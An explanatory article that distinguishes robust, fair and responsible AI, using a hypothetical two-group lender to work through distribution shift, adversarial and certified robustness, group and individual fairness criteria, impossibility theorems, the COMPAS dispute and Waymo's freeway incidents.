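# Robust, responsible and fair AI: how the three standards differ and where they meet

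## What do "robust", "fair" and "responsible" mean when applied to AI?

Robustness, fairness and responsibility are three standards for judging artificial intelligence (AI). A robust system maintains its performance when conditions change. A fair system distributes its decisions, errors and benefits among people without unjustified differences. Responsibility here mainly concerns whether the people who build and use a system foresee its harms, prevent those they can, and answer for and remedy the rest.

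Banks, courts, hospitals and employers use AI in decisions about individual people, and writers on the subject tend to ask that it be robust, fair and responsible all at once, often under the heading "trustworthy AI". *Survey of Trustworthy AI* (Wu, Li and Bouvry, 2023), for example, lists fairness, robustness and accountability (the obligation to explain a decision to someone who can judge it and impose consequences) among ten dimensions. Such a list is a useful reminder, but it can obscure the fact that evidence for one quality is often not evidence for another. A test may show that a loan model performs well in a recession without showing whether it treats women as it treats men. Neither kind of test would show a rejected applicant whom to complain to.

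### Models, systems and organisations

The word "AI" can refer to a trained model, the system around it, or, loosely, the organisation that runs both, so a judgement that is true of one may be false of another.

The model is the part of an AI system that makes predictions. In machine learning, developers choose a mathematical form with many adjustable numbers, called parameters, instead of writing the prediction rules by hand. During training, a computer adjusts the parameters until the model's outputs match the known outcomes of past cases reasonably well, such as whether earlier loan applicants repaid. The parameters usually stay fixed afterwards, and the model turns each new case into an output, such as an estimated 70% chance that an applicant will repay. *What is AI?*, from the OECD, an intergovernmental body whose definitions many regulators have adopted, calls this step "inference"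 and describes the model as a core component of an AI system.

Sun, Parker and colleagues (2026), in *Defining AI Models and AI Systems*, reviewed more than 80 definitions from regulators, standards bodies and other organisations and found that many blur the boundary between a model and a system. For today's neural networks, they propose that a model consists of trained parameters and the architecture that determines how to compute with them. A system consists of one or more models, an interface through which inputs arrive and outputs leave, and the configuration that joins the parts. This agrees with Recital 97 of the EU's AI Act, under which a model becomes a system only when someone adds further components, such as a user interface.

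People can also be components of an AI system. Under a scheme the OECD published in 2019, an AI system needs a part that acts on the world. Sun and colleagues observe that software that only produces a credit score has no such part, unless one counts the bank employee who grants or refuses the loan.

The organisation using a model also affects the outcome. A lender, for example, decides what to use the model for, which staff may overrule it and what score an applicant needs. If the lender raises that cut-off from 70% to 80%, fewer people get loans even though the model hasn't changed.

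A criminal case in Shanghai depended on the difference between a model and a system. Two developers had built a chatbot app, AlienChat, on another company's language model, and the app regularly produced sexually explicit conversations. Charged with producing obscene materials for profit, they argued that the ability to write such text was inherent in the model. The court examined the standing instructions, safety settings and interaction design that the developers had added. It convicted them in September 2025, and they appealed. Under Sun and colleagues' definitions, the developers had changed the system's behaviour without changing the model.

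Researchers can make a similar mistake when they test one component and conclude that the whole system is fair. *Modeling Fairness in Recruitment AI via Information Flow* (2025) uses an existing term for this mistake, the "framing trap". A model may rank job applications fairly, but the recruiter may read only the top five, or few women may have seen the advertisement. According to the Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science, most research on algorithmic bias concerns problems in the model, though bias can enter at any step from framing the problem to deployment.

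The fairness of an AI system can depend on how an organisation uses its output, even when the system and its errors stay the same. Suppose a tool wrongly flags people as likely to reoffend, and does so more often for one group than for another. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Algorithmic Fairness* notes that this seems unfair to the group flagged more often if a flag leads to prison, but not if it leads to helpful services.

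Finally, an assessment covers a system only as it was at the time. Some systems continue to learn after release, and the OECD warns that this can invalidate earlier assurances. For example, a system certified as fair may later become biased.

### A lender with two groups of applicants

A hypothetical lender uses a model to estimate each applicant's chance of repaying, and approves everyone above a cut-off. A thousand people apply from each of two groups, A and B, which might be men and women, or two ethnic groups. In group A 600 applicants would repay, and in group B 300 would. These shares, 60% and 30%, are the groups' base rates.

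A "positive" here is a prediction that the applicant will repay, which leads to a loan. An approved applicant who would repay is a true positive, and one who would default is a false positive. A refused applicant who would have defaulted is a true negative, and one who would have repaid is a false negative. A positive can also be bad for the person concerned, as in a tool that predicts reoffending.

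| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Applicants | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| **Would repay** | **600** | **300** |
| Approved (true positives) | 540 | 270 |
| Refused (false negatives) | 60 | 30 |
| **Would default** | **400** | **700** |
| Approved (false positives) | 40 | 70 |
| Refused (true negatives) | 360 | 630 |
| **Correct decisions** | **900 (90%)** | **900 (90%)** |

Accuracy, the share of decisions that are correct, is 90% in each group, with 540 plus 360 correct decisions out of 1,000 in group A and 270 plus 630 out of 1,000 in group B. This figure is less informative than it looks, because a lender with no model could be right 70% of the time in group B by refusing everyone. The types of error also differ between the groups. Of the 100 errors in group A, 60 are refusals of people who would have repaid, whereas 70 of the 100 in group B are loans that will go bad. A wrongful refusal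 deprives the applicant of a loan, while a bad loan costs the lender money and may leave the borrower with a debt she cannot pay.

It therefore helps to measure the two kinds of error separately. The false-positive rate is the share the lender approves among applicants who would default, and the false-negative rate is the share it refuses among those who would repay. *AI Risks and Trustworthiness* (2023), part of a risk framework from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), lists both rates as measures of accuracy and suggests that testers may also break results down by segments of the data.

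No real lender would know all the figures in the table. Rejected applicants never get the chance to repay or default on that loan, so the lender would have to estimate the numbers of false and true negatives. Predictions about the future are hard to assess even when the outcome is known. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy explains that a score of 0.7 may be accurate if seven in ten people with that score do what the model predicted, even though a particular person among them does not.

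### Three questions about the same table

Robustness is a system's ability to "maintain its level of performance under a variety of circumstances", a definition NIST takes from an international technical specification. A tester therefore needs to compare at least two sets of results for the same system, one from familiar conditions and one from changed conditions.

*Robustness and trustworthiness in AI* (Hornischer, 2026) gives examples of very different kinds of change. A small sticker on a stop sign can lead an image model to classify it as a speed limit sign. A model trained on patients from a few hospitals may be used elsewhere on a different mix of patients. A model that has learned to associate cows with grass may seem to recognise cows perfectly, then fail on a cow in another setting. Loan applicants may alter their behaviour or their forms to suit a bank's model, which changes the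 data the model has to work with.

Robustness for the invented lender depends partly on whether its system would stay 90% accurate if unemployment rose or the lender opened a branch in a poorer town. The table doesn't show this, because all its figures come from one set of conditions. Measuring accuracy under other conditions would not quite be enough for NIST, which also expects a robust system to limit potential harm to people when it operates in an unexpected setting. A lender might do this by sending unusual applications to a member of staff.

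Fairness concerns how the same system treats different people relative to one another. On the comparative view set out in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, like cases should be treated alike, and people disagree about which similarities matter morally. Some philosophers also recognise complaints of unfairness that need no comparison, such as that a system is inaccurate or that nobody can explain its decision to the person affected. Defining fairness as the absence of unjustified differences makes comparison central, as do most statistical tests of fairness.

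The lender approves 580 people from group A and 340 from group B. The table shows the differences between the groups, but deciding whether the difference in base rates justifies the approval gap requires argument about lending, history and law. It may matter why fewer people in group B would repay, for instance if employers have long paid them less. Some unfairness may also not show up in the counts. NIST points out that a system with fairly balanced predictions across groups may still be inaccessible to people with disabilities. Someone who could not use the lender's online form would not be among the 2,000 applicants.

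Responsible conduct concerns what people did before, during and after the system's use, so running the model again would be of little help in assessing it. An investigator would read design records and test reports, ask who approved the launch, and trace a complaint to see whether anyone with authority dealt with it. Wu and colleagues quote a similarly broad OECD account of accountability, under which organisations and individuals should ensure, each according to their role, that a system functions properly throughout its life, and be able to demonstrate this through their actions and decisions.

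A lender could produce exactly the same table whether or not it had good answers about who chose the cut-off, what they knew about group B when they chose it, and whether anyone tested the system before launch. The table also doesn't show whether the 90 applicants who would have repaid but got no loan can find out why and have a person look at their case again.

### Early definitions, and a phrase with two senses

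In *Trustworthy AI*, a short proposal for a conference tutorial, Singh, Vatsa and Ratha (2021) made an early attempt to distinguish some of these terms. Using definitions from Wikipedia, they described "robust AI" as AI that can cope with errors during execution and with erroneous input, and "fair (unbiased) AI" as AI whose results are independent of certain variables, especially sensitive traits such as gender, ethnicity or disability.

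Separating robustness from fairness makes sense, since coping with faults and treating people alike are different achievements, but the definitions are harder to accept as they stand. The definition of robustness is too narrow because faulty input is only part of what can go wrong. In a recession, every applicant may fill in the form correctly and the software may run without an error, while the predictions get worse because the link between income and repayment has changed. The definition of fairness is too strict, since read literally it would count any difference in approvals between groups against the lender, whatever the reason. Limiting it to "unjustified" differences would allow for legitimate reasons, but people would then have to argue about which reasons count.

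Singh and colleagues also defined ethical, safe and dependable AI, but not "responsible AI". They included human conduct under ethical AI, along with the moral behaviour of machines.

The phrase "responsible AI" has since become common. In its narrow sense, it refers to responsible conduct. For *What is the Difference Between AI Ethics, Responsible AI, and Trustworthy AI?*, Lynch (2022) interviewed Cansu Canca, ethics lead at the Institute for Experiential AI, who called the phrase shorthand for the responsible development and use of AI. She insisted that responsibility lies with the people who design systems and the structures they work in, not with the AI itself. Her colleague Ricardo Baeza-Yates added that the law has extended responsibility from persons to institutions, so it makes sense to speak of a responsible bank.

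Other people use "responsible AI" as an umbrella term for every desirable property, including fairness and robustness. Switching between the two senses can make an empty statement look like a finding. "Responsible AI is fair" is true by definition in the broad sense. In the narrow sense, it means that people who take proper care end up with fair systems, which may well be false.

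## How is an AI system judged robust?

NIST defines robustness as a system's ability to maintain its performance as conditions vary, a definition it takes from the technical specification ISO/IEC TS 5723:2022. To test a system against this definition, a tester must first choose a measure of performance, a set of conditions, and the largest acceptable drop in performance. NIST leaves metrics and thresholds to human judgement, so two careful testers who choose differently may reach opposite verdicts on the same system.

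### Performance, circumstances and tolerance

Whether a model is judged robust can depend on the performance measure. Suppose that 900 of the invented lender's 2,000 applicants would repay, and a recession cuts that number to 500. The model still approves 90% of those who would repay and 10% of those who would default. It makes 1,800 correct decisions, as before, so its accuracy is still 90%. But it now approves 450 good loans and 150 bad ones, and the share of loans that go bad rises from 12% to 25%. A lender that tracked only accuracy would not notice the change until borrowers defaulted. *Rethinking Robustness in Machine Learning* criticises the habit of measuring robustness to changed data mainly by accuracy and similar scores as lacking a theoretical justification.

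Researchers also disagree about which circumstances a robust model should handle. According to *Connecting Algorithmic Fairness to Quality Dimensions in Machine Learning in Official Statistics* (2024), different communities use the word "robustness" in senses that hardly overlap. Some mean that a model withstands attackers, who may corrupt its training data or alter the inputs it receives later. Others mean that a model built on one set of data still works for a different population or period. *Towards Trustworthy and Aligned Machine Learning* (2023) adds that the change should be "tolerable", meaning that it preserves the features that make the answer correct. For example, a photograph of a cow on a beach is a reasonable test because the cow is still there, but cropping out the cow would remove what the model is supposed to recognize.

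The acceptable drop in accuracy depends on how the system is used. A film recommender can lose five percentage points without much harm, but a hospital might withdraw a diagnostic model that lost two.

### Testing on data from somewhere else

The simplest test concerns distribution shift, a difference between the data a system was built on and the data it meets in use. Write L(Q) for the model's average loss on cases from a source Q:

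L(Q) = E[loss(f(x), y)], with (x, y) drawn from Q

Here x is an input, y the correct answer, f(x) the model's output, and E an average over cases. P is the source of the original data, and Q is the source of the new data. The loss is a number that grows as the output gets worse. If the loss is 1 for a wrong answer and 0 for a right one, L(Q) is the error rate on the new data. The system passes if L(Q) − L(P) is no larger than the tolerated drop.

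The test requires cases from Q with their correct answers, which can take a long time to collect. A lender entering a new town would wait years to learn who repaid. It could estimate the result sooner from its old data if it had reason to expect only a covariate shift, in which the mix of inputs changes but the relation between inputs and answers doesn't. For example, more low-income people might apply, while people at each income level repaid as often as before. The old data would be a poor guide in a recession, which may change how often people at each income level repay.

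L(Q) is an average over one source, and the tester may not know which source the system will face. A more cautious tester can choose a set of possible sources and look at the worst:

max L(Q), over every Q in the chosen set

If the lender's error rate is 8% in a capital city and 25% in a mining town, and the city supplies 90% of applicants and the town the rest, the overall error rate is 9.7%. It would rise to 16.5% if the town supplied half the applicants, and it couldn't exceed 25% under any mix. A developer who reduces the error rate in the worst place therefore protects the system against every change in the mix. (If the sources are groups of people rather than places, the same formula gives worst-group performance, which also matters for fairness.) This doesn't protect against changes within the town, such as the mine closing. The developer could include such changes by choosing a larger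 set, but the model might then perform worse in ordinary years to guard against changes that never happen.

### Small changes chosen to cause errors

An attacker can do more than wait for an unlucky shift. An adversarial perturbation is a small change to an input, chosen to make a model err. Testers measure the damage by taking the worst allowed change to each input, then averaging over inputs:

E[max loss(f(x + d), y)], over every change d within a set limit

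For images, the limit is usually on how much an attacker may change any one colour value. Many experiments use CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs in ten classes, with a limit of 8/255. Colour values run from 0 to 255, so the attacker may raise or lower each one by up to eight, or about 3% of the range. People can generally still see what the altered picture shows.

The difficulty is the "max". For a neural network, finding the worst change exactly is an NP-hard problem, which means that no known method stays fast as networks grow. Melis, Martínez Del Rincón and Sharma (2026), in *Improving Certified Robustness via Adversarial Distillation*, describe how researchers approach the value from two sides:

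loss found by an attack ≤ true worst-case loss ≤ bound from a proof

An attack program usually calculates which small change to the pixels would raise the loss fastest, makes that change, brings the image back within the limit if necessary, and repeats. It may miss the worst change, so surviving an attack is evidence of robustness but not proof. The standard test for images, AutoAttack, combines four attacks, and a model's "robust accuracy" is the share of images it still classifies correctly.

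Adversarial training uses attacks to improve the model. At each training step, the computer attacks the current model by altering a batch of training images, then adjusts the parameters to reduce the loss on the altered images. At the next step, it attacks the adjusted model, which may have new weaknesses. In effect, training minimises an estimate of the worst-case loss instead of the ordinary average loss.

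Training on altered images seems to be essential for copying a model's robustness. Melis and colleagues trained "student" models to reproduce the answers of an adversarially trained "teacher" that classified 42.48% of CIFAR-10 images correctly under attack. A student that saw only unaltered images classified 81.32% of ordinary images correctly, slightly more than the teacher, but only 0.52% under attack. A student that had to give the teacher's answers on altered images classified 41.64% correctly under attack.

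The method takes a lot of computation because each attack has several steps. Some versions shorten the attack to reduce this, but they can fail through "catastrophic overfitting", a sudden loss of resistance to attack that doesn't show up in the training loss. In *Catastrophic Overfitting is Weight Drift the Training Loss Cannot See* (2026), a strong method of this shorter kind avoided collapse in only about half of its runs. With an added safeguard, none of four runs collapsed, and a small network averaged 50.45% robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 at the 8/255 limit.

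Larger models do better. *VanillaBench* (Bunzel, 2026) reviewed 186 models from RobustBench, a public ranking of adversarially trained image classifiers. The best model on CIFAR-10 correctly classified 75.28% of images under attack and 93.6% of ordinary ones. On ImageNet, a harder collection with a thousand classes, the best model reached 62.12% under attack and 78.80% on ordinary images, even though the limit on the attacker's changes to each image was half as large. The newest model in the ranking dates from 2024, so these figures may understate what is possible now.

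Bunzel mainly examined how much accuracy models lose when they are made robust. The best ordinary classifiers reach 99.5% on CIFAR-10 and 91% on ImageNet, well above the most robust models, but some of that gap comes from the choice of network. Compared with ordinary models of the same or a similar design, the robust models were on average 7.6 points less accurate on CIFAR-10 and 8.5 points less accurate on ImageNet. Such losses may not affect every group of people equally.

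Whether robustness justifies the loss of accuracy on unaltered images depends on how often attacks happen. Suppose an ordinary CIFAR-10 model with 99.5% accuracy fails on every attacked image, as the student trained on unaltered images very nearly did. The most robust model would then make fewer errors overall only if attackers altered more than about 7% of the images. This calculation treats all errors as equally bad, which is doubtful when an attacker can choose when to cause one. A system that controls a door lock might therefore need the robust model even if attacks were much rarer.

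### Proving that no small change matters

Certified robustness replaces the search for a harmful change with a proof that none exists within the limit. The proof is short for a simple model. Suppose a lender calculates an applicant's score as twice her income minus her debt, both on a standard scale, and approves scores above zero. One applicant scores 0.5. If her recorded income and debt could each be wrong by at most 0.1, her score could fall by at most 2 × 0.1 + 0.1 = 0.3. It would still be at least 0.2, so the lender would approve her despite any errors of that size.

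A neural network passes its input through many layers, which makes the arithmetic harder. One method, interval bound propagation, calculates the lowest and highest value that each number in the first layer could take, uses those ranges to calculate ranges for the second layer, and so on to the output. The prediction is certified if the correct class has the highest score even when its own score is at the bottom of its range and the others are at the top of theirs. The ranges include combinations of values that no real input could produce, and they widen from layer to layer, so the method often fails to certify predictions that are safe.

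Developers can train a network to keep these ranges narrow. Melis and colleagues combined this training with learning from a robust teacher and certified 35.84% of CIFAR-10 images at the 8/255 limit. That was the best result for the usual type of network, although a specialised design had reached 40.39%. At a limit of 2/255, their method certified 65.08%.

| CIFAR-10, limit 8/255 | Correct on ordinary images | Correct under attack | Proved correct |
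|---|---|---|---|
| Adversarially trained teacher | 73.55% | 41.99% | about 0% |
| Student trained for certification | 53.69% | 36.69% | 35.84% |

The student's true robust accuracy must lie between 35.84% and 36.69%, while the teacher's could be anywhere from about zero to 41.99%. The teacher's lower figure rests on only the first ten images, none of which the verification program could certify within a 1,000-second limit. The teacher may well be more robust than the student, but nobody can currently prove it. Gaining certainty about the student's robustness also lowered ordinary accuracy by almost twenty points.

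Hornischer proves that, under plausible assumptions, no future method could certify every input of a useful model. Suppose a lender decides on income and debt alone, and must give the same answer to any two applicants who differ by at most €100 in one figure and match in the other. If it approves an applicant earning €50,000, it must approve one with the same debt earning €49,900, then one earning €49,800, and eventually one with no income. If every combination of income and debt is possible, such steps up or down connect any applicant to any other, so the lender must approve everyone or no one. The same argument applies to images if one can turn any realistic image into any other through tiny changes that each produce a realistic image.

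Any useful classifier has some inputs close to a boundary, where a small change alters the answer, rightly or wrongly. This is a good reason to report the share of inputs that a model handles robustly rather than require robustness on every input. Hornischer considers letting the size of the change a model must withstand vary from input to input, but thinks this is too weak because that size could be tiny. He finds a probabilistic definition more promising.

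### What averages can hide

A model with a high average score can still fail often at tasks that require many correct answers in a row. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) tested 18 language models on 544 questions that most people find easy, such as how many coffee mugs in a picture have no steam rising from them. The questions were grouped into 136 families of four, each with an original and three close variants that might rename things or change the layout. The researchers asked each model every question six times.

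The five best models answered 96% to 98% of questions correctly on a single try. Kelly and colleagues also estimated how often a model would be right every time if it answered each of the four questions in a family four times. On this measure, the same five models averaged 86%, ranging from 80.5% to 92.4%.

If a model answers a question correctly c times out of six, the chance that four randomly chosen attempts are all correct is C(c, 4)/C(6, 4), where C(n, 4) is the number of ways to choose four things from n. The family's score is the product of these chances over its four questions. A model that is right on all 24 attempts scores 1. One wrong answer reduces the chance for that question to 5/15, and so the family's score to one third. This scoring widens the differences between models. Claude Opus 5.5 was 6.6 points behind GPT-6.2 Astra on single attempts, but 29.4 points behind on whole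 families.

The result would be much worse if errors fell at random. A model with a 97% chance of getting each answer right would get sixteen in a row right only about 61% of the time. The leading models did better because their errors were concentrated in particular questions. In one family of questions about spatial reasoning, 15 of the 18 models failed on the same variant, which accounted for 78 wrong answers, compared with 11 for the other three variants combined. Testing only those three would have made the models look nearly perfect at the task.

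These figures do not measure how often the models fail at easy tasks in general, because Kelly and colleagues deliberately targeted weak spots by keeping only questions that at least one of a panel of earlier models had got wrong. People answered 90.8% of the original questions correctly, but they didn't face the variants or repeated attempts, so nobody knows whether they would beat 86%. The exam also counts a refusal to answer as a failure, which lowered Claude Opus 5.5's score for whole families from 67.4% to 63.0%.

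The stakes are higher with driverless cars. Waymo, which runs robotaxis in several American cities, says that over more than 270 million driverless miles up to June 2026, its cars were in 82% fewer injury crashes than comparable human drivers. On November 5, three of its cars drove into an active construction closure on a freeway south of San Francisco (Sataua, 2026, *Waymo says its robotaxis crash far less than humans*, Fortune). Another had tried to get around police cars that were holding back traffic. California's Department of Motor Vehicles called Waymo's freeway operations an "imminent hazard to public safety" and barred its driverless cars from freeways.

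The company's figure and the regulator's judgement can both be right. Waymo says that the recent incidents caused no collisions or injuries. If so, they did not add to its count of injury crashes, however dangerous it is to drive among road workers. Even a measure that included them might barely change, because closed lanes make up a tiny part of the 270 million miles. A tester would have to examine construction zones separately to learn how the cars handle them.

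There was already reason to do so. Roads & Bridges' *Why Did Waymo Pull Its Robotaxis Off Highways?* reports that earlier in the year Waymo had recalled about 4,000 cars after 13 incidents in closed freeway construction zones around Phoenix and San Francisco. Waymo made corrections and gradually resumed freeway rides from late July, but the problem returned. eWeek's *Waymo Pulls Nearly 4,000 Robotaxis From Freeways After Recall* also mentions trouble with flooded roads, a blackout that left traffic signals dark, and school buses that the cars failed to recognise. Each of these conditions is rare, but a large fleet will meet some rare condition quite often.

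A favourable average can hide large differences between places, even when it comes from an independent body. The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, an American research body, found 1.28 crashes per million miles for Waymo and 4.06 for human drivers, making Waymo's rate 68% lower, according to TechSpot's *Waymo robotaxis crashed 68% less often than human drivers* (2026). ABC7 San Francisco's *Study finds lower crash rate for Waymo vehicles in San Francisco* (2026) reports that Waymo's rate was 76% lower in Phoenix and 71% lower in Los Angeles, but only 35% lower in San Francisco. Each percentage compares Waymo with local drivers, so the smaller gap in San Francisco may simply mean that people crash less there. A test of robustness would compare Waymo's own crash rate across the three cities.

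Bryan Reimer, who studies automated vehicles at MIT, told Sataua that Waymo's software and vehicles keep changing, so many of the recorded miles may have been driven by a system that no longer exists. If so, the average combines results from different systems, and a tester can't tell from it how robust the current one is.

### Robustly doing the wrong thing

A model can pass a robustness test for reasons that won't keep it stable in other conditions. *Robust for the Wrong Reasons* (2026) examined both the answers and the internal activity of language models responding to users who were sceptical about science. Two of the models, Qwen and Mistral, appeared robust at first. Qwen's internal activity reflected the user's scepticism, and the model countered it. Mistral's barely reflected it, and its answers shifted under sustained pressure or on a different subject. A tester who saw only the first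 set of answers would have rated the two models equally and wrongly expected Mistral to remain stable.

A more basic limitation is that every formula above takes y, the correct answer, as given. Suppose the lender had no good records of repayment, so it trained its model on its loan officers' past decisions, and the officers had been harsher on group B than on group A. A model that reproduced their decisions in every branch, in good years and bad, and despite every small error on the form would pass all of these tests. Adversarial training might make it reproduce the officers' harshness more reliably. What counts as a correct answer, like the choice of which failures matter, is partly a question of values. The lender could discover its mistake by checking whether the approved borrowers in group B repaid more often than those in group A, which might suggest that the officers had held group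 B to a higher standard. But none of the robustness tests requires this check of the answers themselves.

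## How is an AI system judged fair?

A lender could expose its loan officers' harshness toward one group by comparing how often approved borrowers in each group repay. This is one of several statistical tests of fairness. All of them measure differences between groups, usually a protected group (people who share a trait, such as sex or ethnic origin, on which the law forbids discrimination) and everyone else. But the tests compare different sets of people within these groups, so a model can pass one test and fail another.

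Removing sex and ethnicity from a loan application form does not ensure that the lender's model is fair, because other details often reveal an applicant's group. The languages she speaks at home, for example, may indicate her ethnicity almost as well as a direct answer. *Equality of Opportunity in Supervised Learning* (Hardt, Price and Srebro, 2016) calls the removal of such attributes "fairness through unawareness" and rejects it for this reason. The lender therefore has to examine the model's results, which requires knowing who belongs to which group.

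### Four tests of the same lender

Benítez-Peña, Kolic and colleagues (2026), in *Trade-offs Between Individual and Group Fairness in Machine Learning*, name four criteria as the most widely used. Applied to the lender's 2,000 applicants, they give these results:

| Criterion | What must be equal across groups | Group A | Group B | Met? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Demographic parity | Share of all applicants approved | 580 of 1,000 (58%) | 340 of 1,000 (34%) | No |
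| Equal opportunity | Share approved among those who would repay (true-positive rate) | 540 of 600 (90%) | 270 of 300 (90%) | Yes |
| Equalised odds | True-positive rate, and share approved among those who would default (false-positive rate) | 90%, and 40 of 400 (10%) | 90%, and 70 of 700 (10%) | Yes |
| Predictive parity | Share who would repay among those approved | 540 of 580 (93.1%) | 270 of 340 (79.4%) | No |

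The model is fair by equalised odds, which includes equal opportunity, and unfair by demographic parity and predictive parity.

Demographic parity is the only one of the four that doesn't depend on who would repay. This is an advantage when the records of past outcomes are biased, but Hardt and colleagues raise two objections. A lender could satisfy it by choosing carefully in group A and approving people in group B at random, as long as it approved the same percentage of each group. Demographic parity also rules out a perfect model, which would approve 60% of group A and 30% of group B. To approve 58% of group B, the lender would have to make 580 loans when only 300 people in the group would repay, so at least 280 borrowers would default.

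Hardt and colleagues prefer equalised odds partly because a perfect model always satisfies it. They also argue that it puts the burden of poor data on the lender, which must improve its data on group B or accept a higher error rate in group A as well, rather than simply making more mistakes about group B. Equal opportunity is a weaker requirement that protects only the people who would repay. A lender could satisfy it while making far more bad loans to one group, which would leave many of that group's members with debts they couldn't pay.

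Predictive parity matters most to people who act on the model's output. In the example, 6.9% of the loans to group A and 20.6% of those to group B go bad. An employee who can overrule the model would have reason to be more suspicious of its approvals in group B, even though the model makes each kind of error at the same rate in both groups.

### Why the lender can't pass every test

The conflict follows from simple arithmetic. Let p be a group's base rate, TPR and FPR its true-positive and false-positive rates, and PPV (positive predictive value) the share of approved applicants who would repay. Out of n applicants, the lender makes TPR × p × n good loans and FPR × (1 − p) × n bad ones. The ratio of bad loans to good ones is therefore

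[FPR × (1 − p)] / [TPR × p]

But PPV is the share of loans that are good, so the same ratio is also (1 − PPV)/PPV. Setting the two expressions equal and rearranging gives

FPR = [p/(1 − p)] × [(1 − PPV)/PPV] × TPR

The false-positive rate is 1.5 × 0.074 × 0.9, or 10%, for group A and 0.43 × 0.259 × 0.9, also 10%, for group B. The first factor depends only on the base rate and is 3.5 times as large for group A. If the lender made PPV and TPR equal across the groups, the false-positive rate would therefore have to be 3.5 times as high in group A.

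Suppose the lender wants 93.1% of approved applicants in group B to repay, as in group A. If it still approves 270 people in group B who would repay, it can approve only 20 who would default, instead of 70. That would take better predictions, and it would reduce group B's false-positive rate to 2.9% while group A's stayed at 10%. Without better predictions, the lender could raise the cut-off for group B. It might then approve 135 people who would repay and 10 who would default, which also gives 93.1%, but it would refuse more than half of the applicants in group B who would repay.

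Chouldechova (2017) used this formula in *Fair prediction with disparate impact* to prove that a model with predictive parity cannot also have equal false-positive and false-negative rates when base rates differ. The conflict disappears if base rates are equal, because the formula's first factor is then the same for both groups. It also disappears if the lender never approves anyone who would default, because PPV is then 100% and the false-positive rate is zero in both groups.

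A related theorem, from Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan's *Inherent Trade-Offs in the Fair Determination of Risk Scores* (2016), covers models that give scores instead of yes-or-no answers. It involves three conditions. Scores should be calibrated within each group, so that of the people given a 70% chance of repaying, 70% do. The average score of people who would repay should be the same in both groups, and so should the average score of people who would default. All three conditions can hold only if the two groups have equal base rates or the model predicts perfectly.

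The core of the proof is short. Let r be the average score of people who would repay and s the average score of people who would default, both the same across groups. In a calibrated group, the average score of all members equals the base rate, so

p = p × r + (1 − p) × s

For given r and s, only one value of p satisfies this equation, so two groups with different base rates can't both satisfy it. The only exception is r = 1 and s = 0, where every repayer scores 100% and every defaulter 0%. Kleinberg and colleagues also proved that a score can approximately meet the conditions only if the base rates are nearly equal or prediction is nearly perfect. The result applies to human judges and loan officers as well as software.

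The exceptions are little help in practice. Lenders can't perfectly predict who will repay, and equal base rates guarantee only that some fair set of scores exists. One such set gives every applicant the same score, which wouldn't help a lender decide whom to approve.

Even a single fairness criterion can limit a model's overall performance. *No-Free-Fairness* (Than, 2026) proves that requiring equal performance across groups does this when outcomes in one group are inherently uncertain. If the best possible model would still misjudge 15% of group B, a lender that insists on equal error rates must accept an error rate of at least 15% in group A too.

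### The dispute over COMPAS

These theorems grew out of a public argument about COMPAS, a tool that American courts use to estimate whether a defendant will commit another crime. Northpointe, the company that sold it, scored defendants from 1 to 10. In 2016 the investigative news organisation ProPublica obtained the scores of people arrested in Broward County, Florida, in 2013 and 2014, and checked who was arrested again within two years. It counted scores of 5 and above as "higher risk". ProPublica's *How We Analyzed the COMPAS Recidivism Algorithm* gives the counts for 7,214 defendants, from which these figures come:

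| | Black defendants | White defendants |
|---|---|---|
| Arrested again within two years | 51% | 39% |
| Rated higher risk, among those not arrested again | 44.9% | 23.5% |
| Rated low risk, among those arrested again | 28.0% | 47.7% |
| Arrested again, among those rated higher risk | 63% | 59% |

A "positive" is now a prediction of reoffending, so a false positive harms the defendant. ProPublica concluded from the second and third rows that the tool was biased against black defendants. Northpointe pointed to the last row and replied that a higher-risk rating meant about the same for both races. Flores, Bechtel and Lowenkamp also found the tool to be calibrated and defended it in *False Positives, False Negatives, and False Analyses*. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) concludes that both sides were right because they were measuring different things.

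ProPublica's *Bias in Criminal Risk Scores Is Mathematically Inevitable, Researchers Say* reports that Kleinberg at first hoped to fix the tool. His team and three others, working separately, found that while the groups' rearrest rates differed, no score could both produce equal error rates and predict rearrest equally well for each group. Chouldechova reinterpreted the scores so that errors were equally common for both races. Among defendants rated higher risk, the share arrested again then stayed at 59% for white defendants but rose from 63% to 69% for black defendants, so the rating no longer indicated a similar chance of rearrest for both. Broward County told ProPublica that it had not changed how it used the scores.

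The mathematics doesn't show that the two complaints are equally serious. Chouldechova calculated what would happen if defendants rated higher-risk received the longest permitted sentence and those rated low-risk received the shortest. Among people who do not reoffend, the average difference in sentence between black and white defendants would equal the difference between the longest and shortest sentences multiplied by the difference in false-positive rates. If those sentences were twelve months and no prison, black defendants who do not reoffend would serve about two and a half months more on average than white defendants who do not.

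Differences in age, sex, earlier offences and the seriousness of the charge do not explain the whole gap in false-positive rates between black and white defendants. After Chouldechova adjusted for these differences, the odds of a higher-risk rating among defendants who were not arrested again were still 1.72 times as high for black defendants as for white defendants.

The data also contained a processing error. Barenstein (2019), in *ProPublica's COMPAS Data Revisited*, found that it had inflated the overall two-year rearrest rate from 36.2% to 45.1%. This affects the last row of the table, because extra reoffenders make any higher-risk rating look more accurate. It barely affects the false-positive and false-negative rates, on which ProPublica based its case, because the false-positive rate is calculated only among people who were not rearrested and the false-negative rate only among those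 who were.

A harder problem is that the data record arrests, and many crimes never lead to one. Chouldechova cites FBI figures showing that American police solved 46% of violent crimes and 19.4% of property crimes, so some of the people counted as "false positives" had probably reoffended without being caught. If the police catch offenders of one race more often, the base rates are wrong too. *The Overstated Cost of AI Fairness in Criminal Justice* (2026) emphasises that the designers of such a tool choose the outcome it predicts as a proxy for what they want to know. Any bias in that choice affects both equalised odds and predictive parity.

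### Fairness to one person

A group statistic gives little comfort to a refused applicant who learns that someone just like her got a loan. Dwork, Hardt and colleagues (2011), in *Fairness Through Awareness*, proposed a definition for such cases, now known as individual fairness, under which a system must treat similar people similarly:

D(M(x), M(z)) ≤ d(x, z)

Here x and z are two people, and d(x, z) measures from 0 to 1 how much they differ in ways that matter for the decision. M(x) gives the chance of each outcome for x, and D measures how far the chances of the two people differ. If two loan applicants are 0.05 apart, their chances of approval may differ by at most five percentage points. (The condition resembles a robustness requirement, since it stops a small change in the input from having a large effect on the output.)

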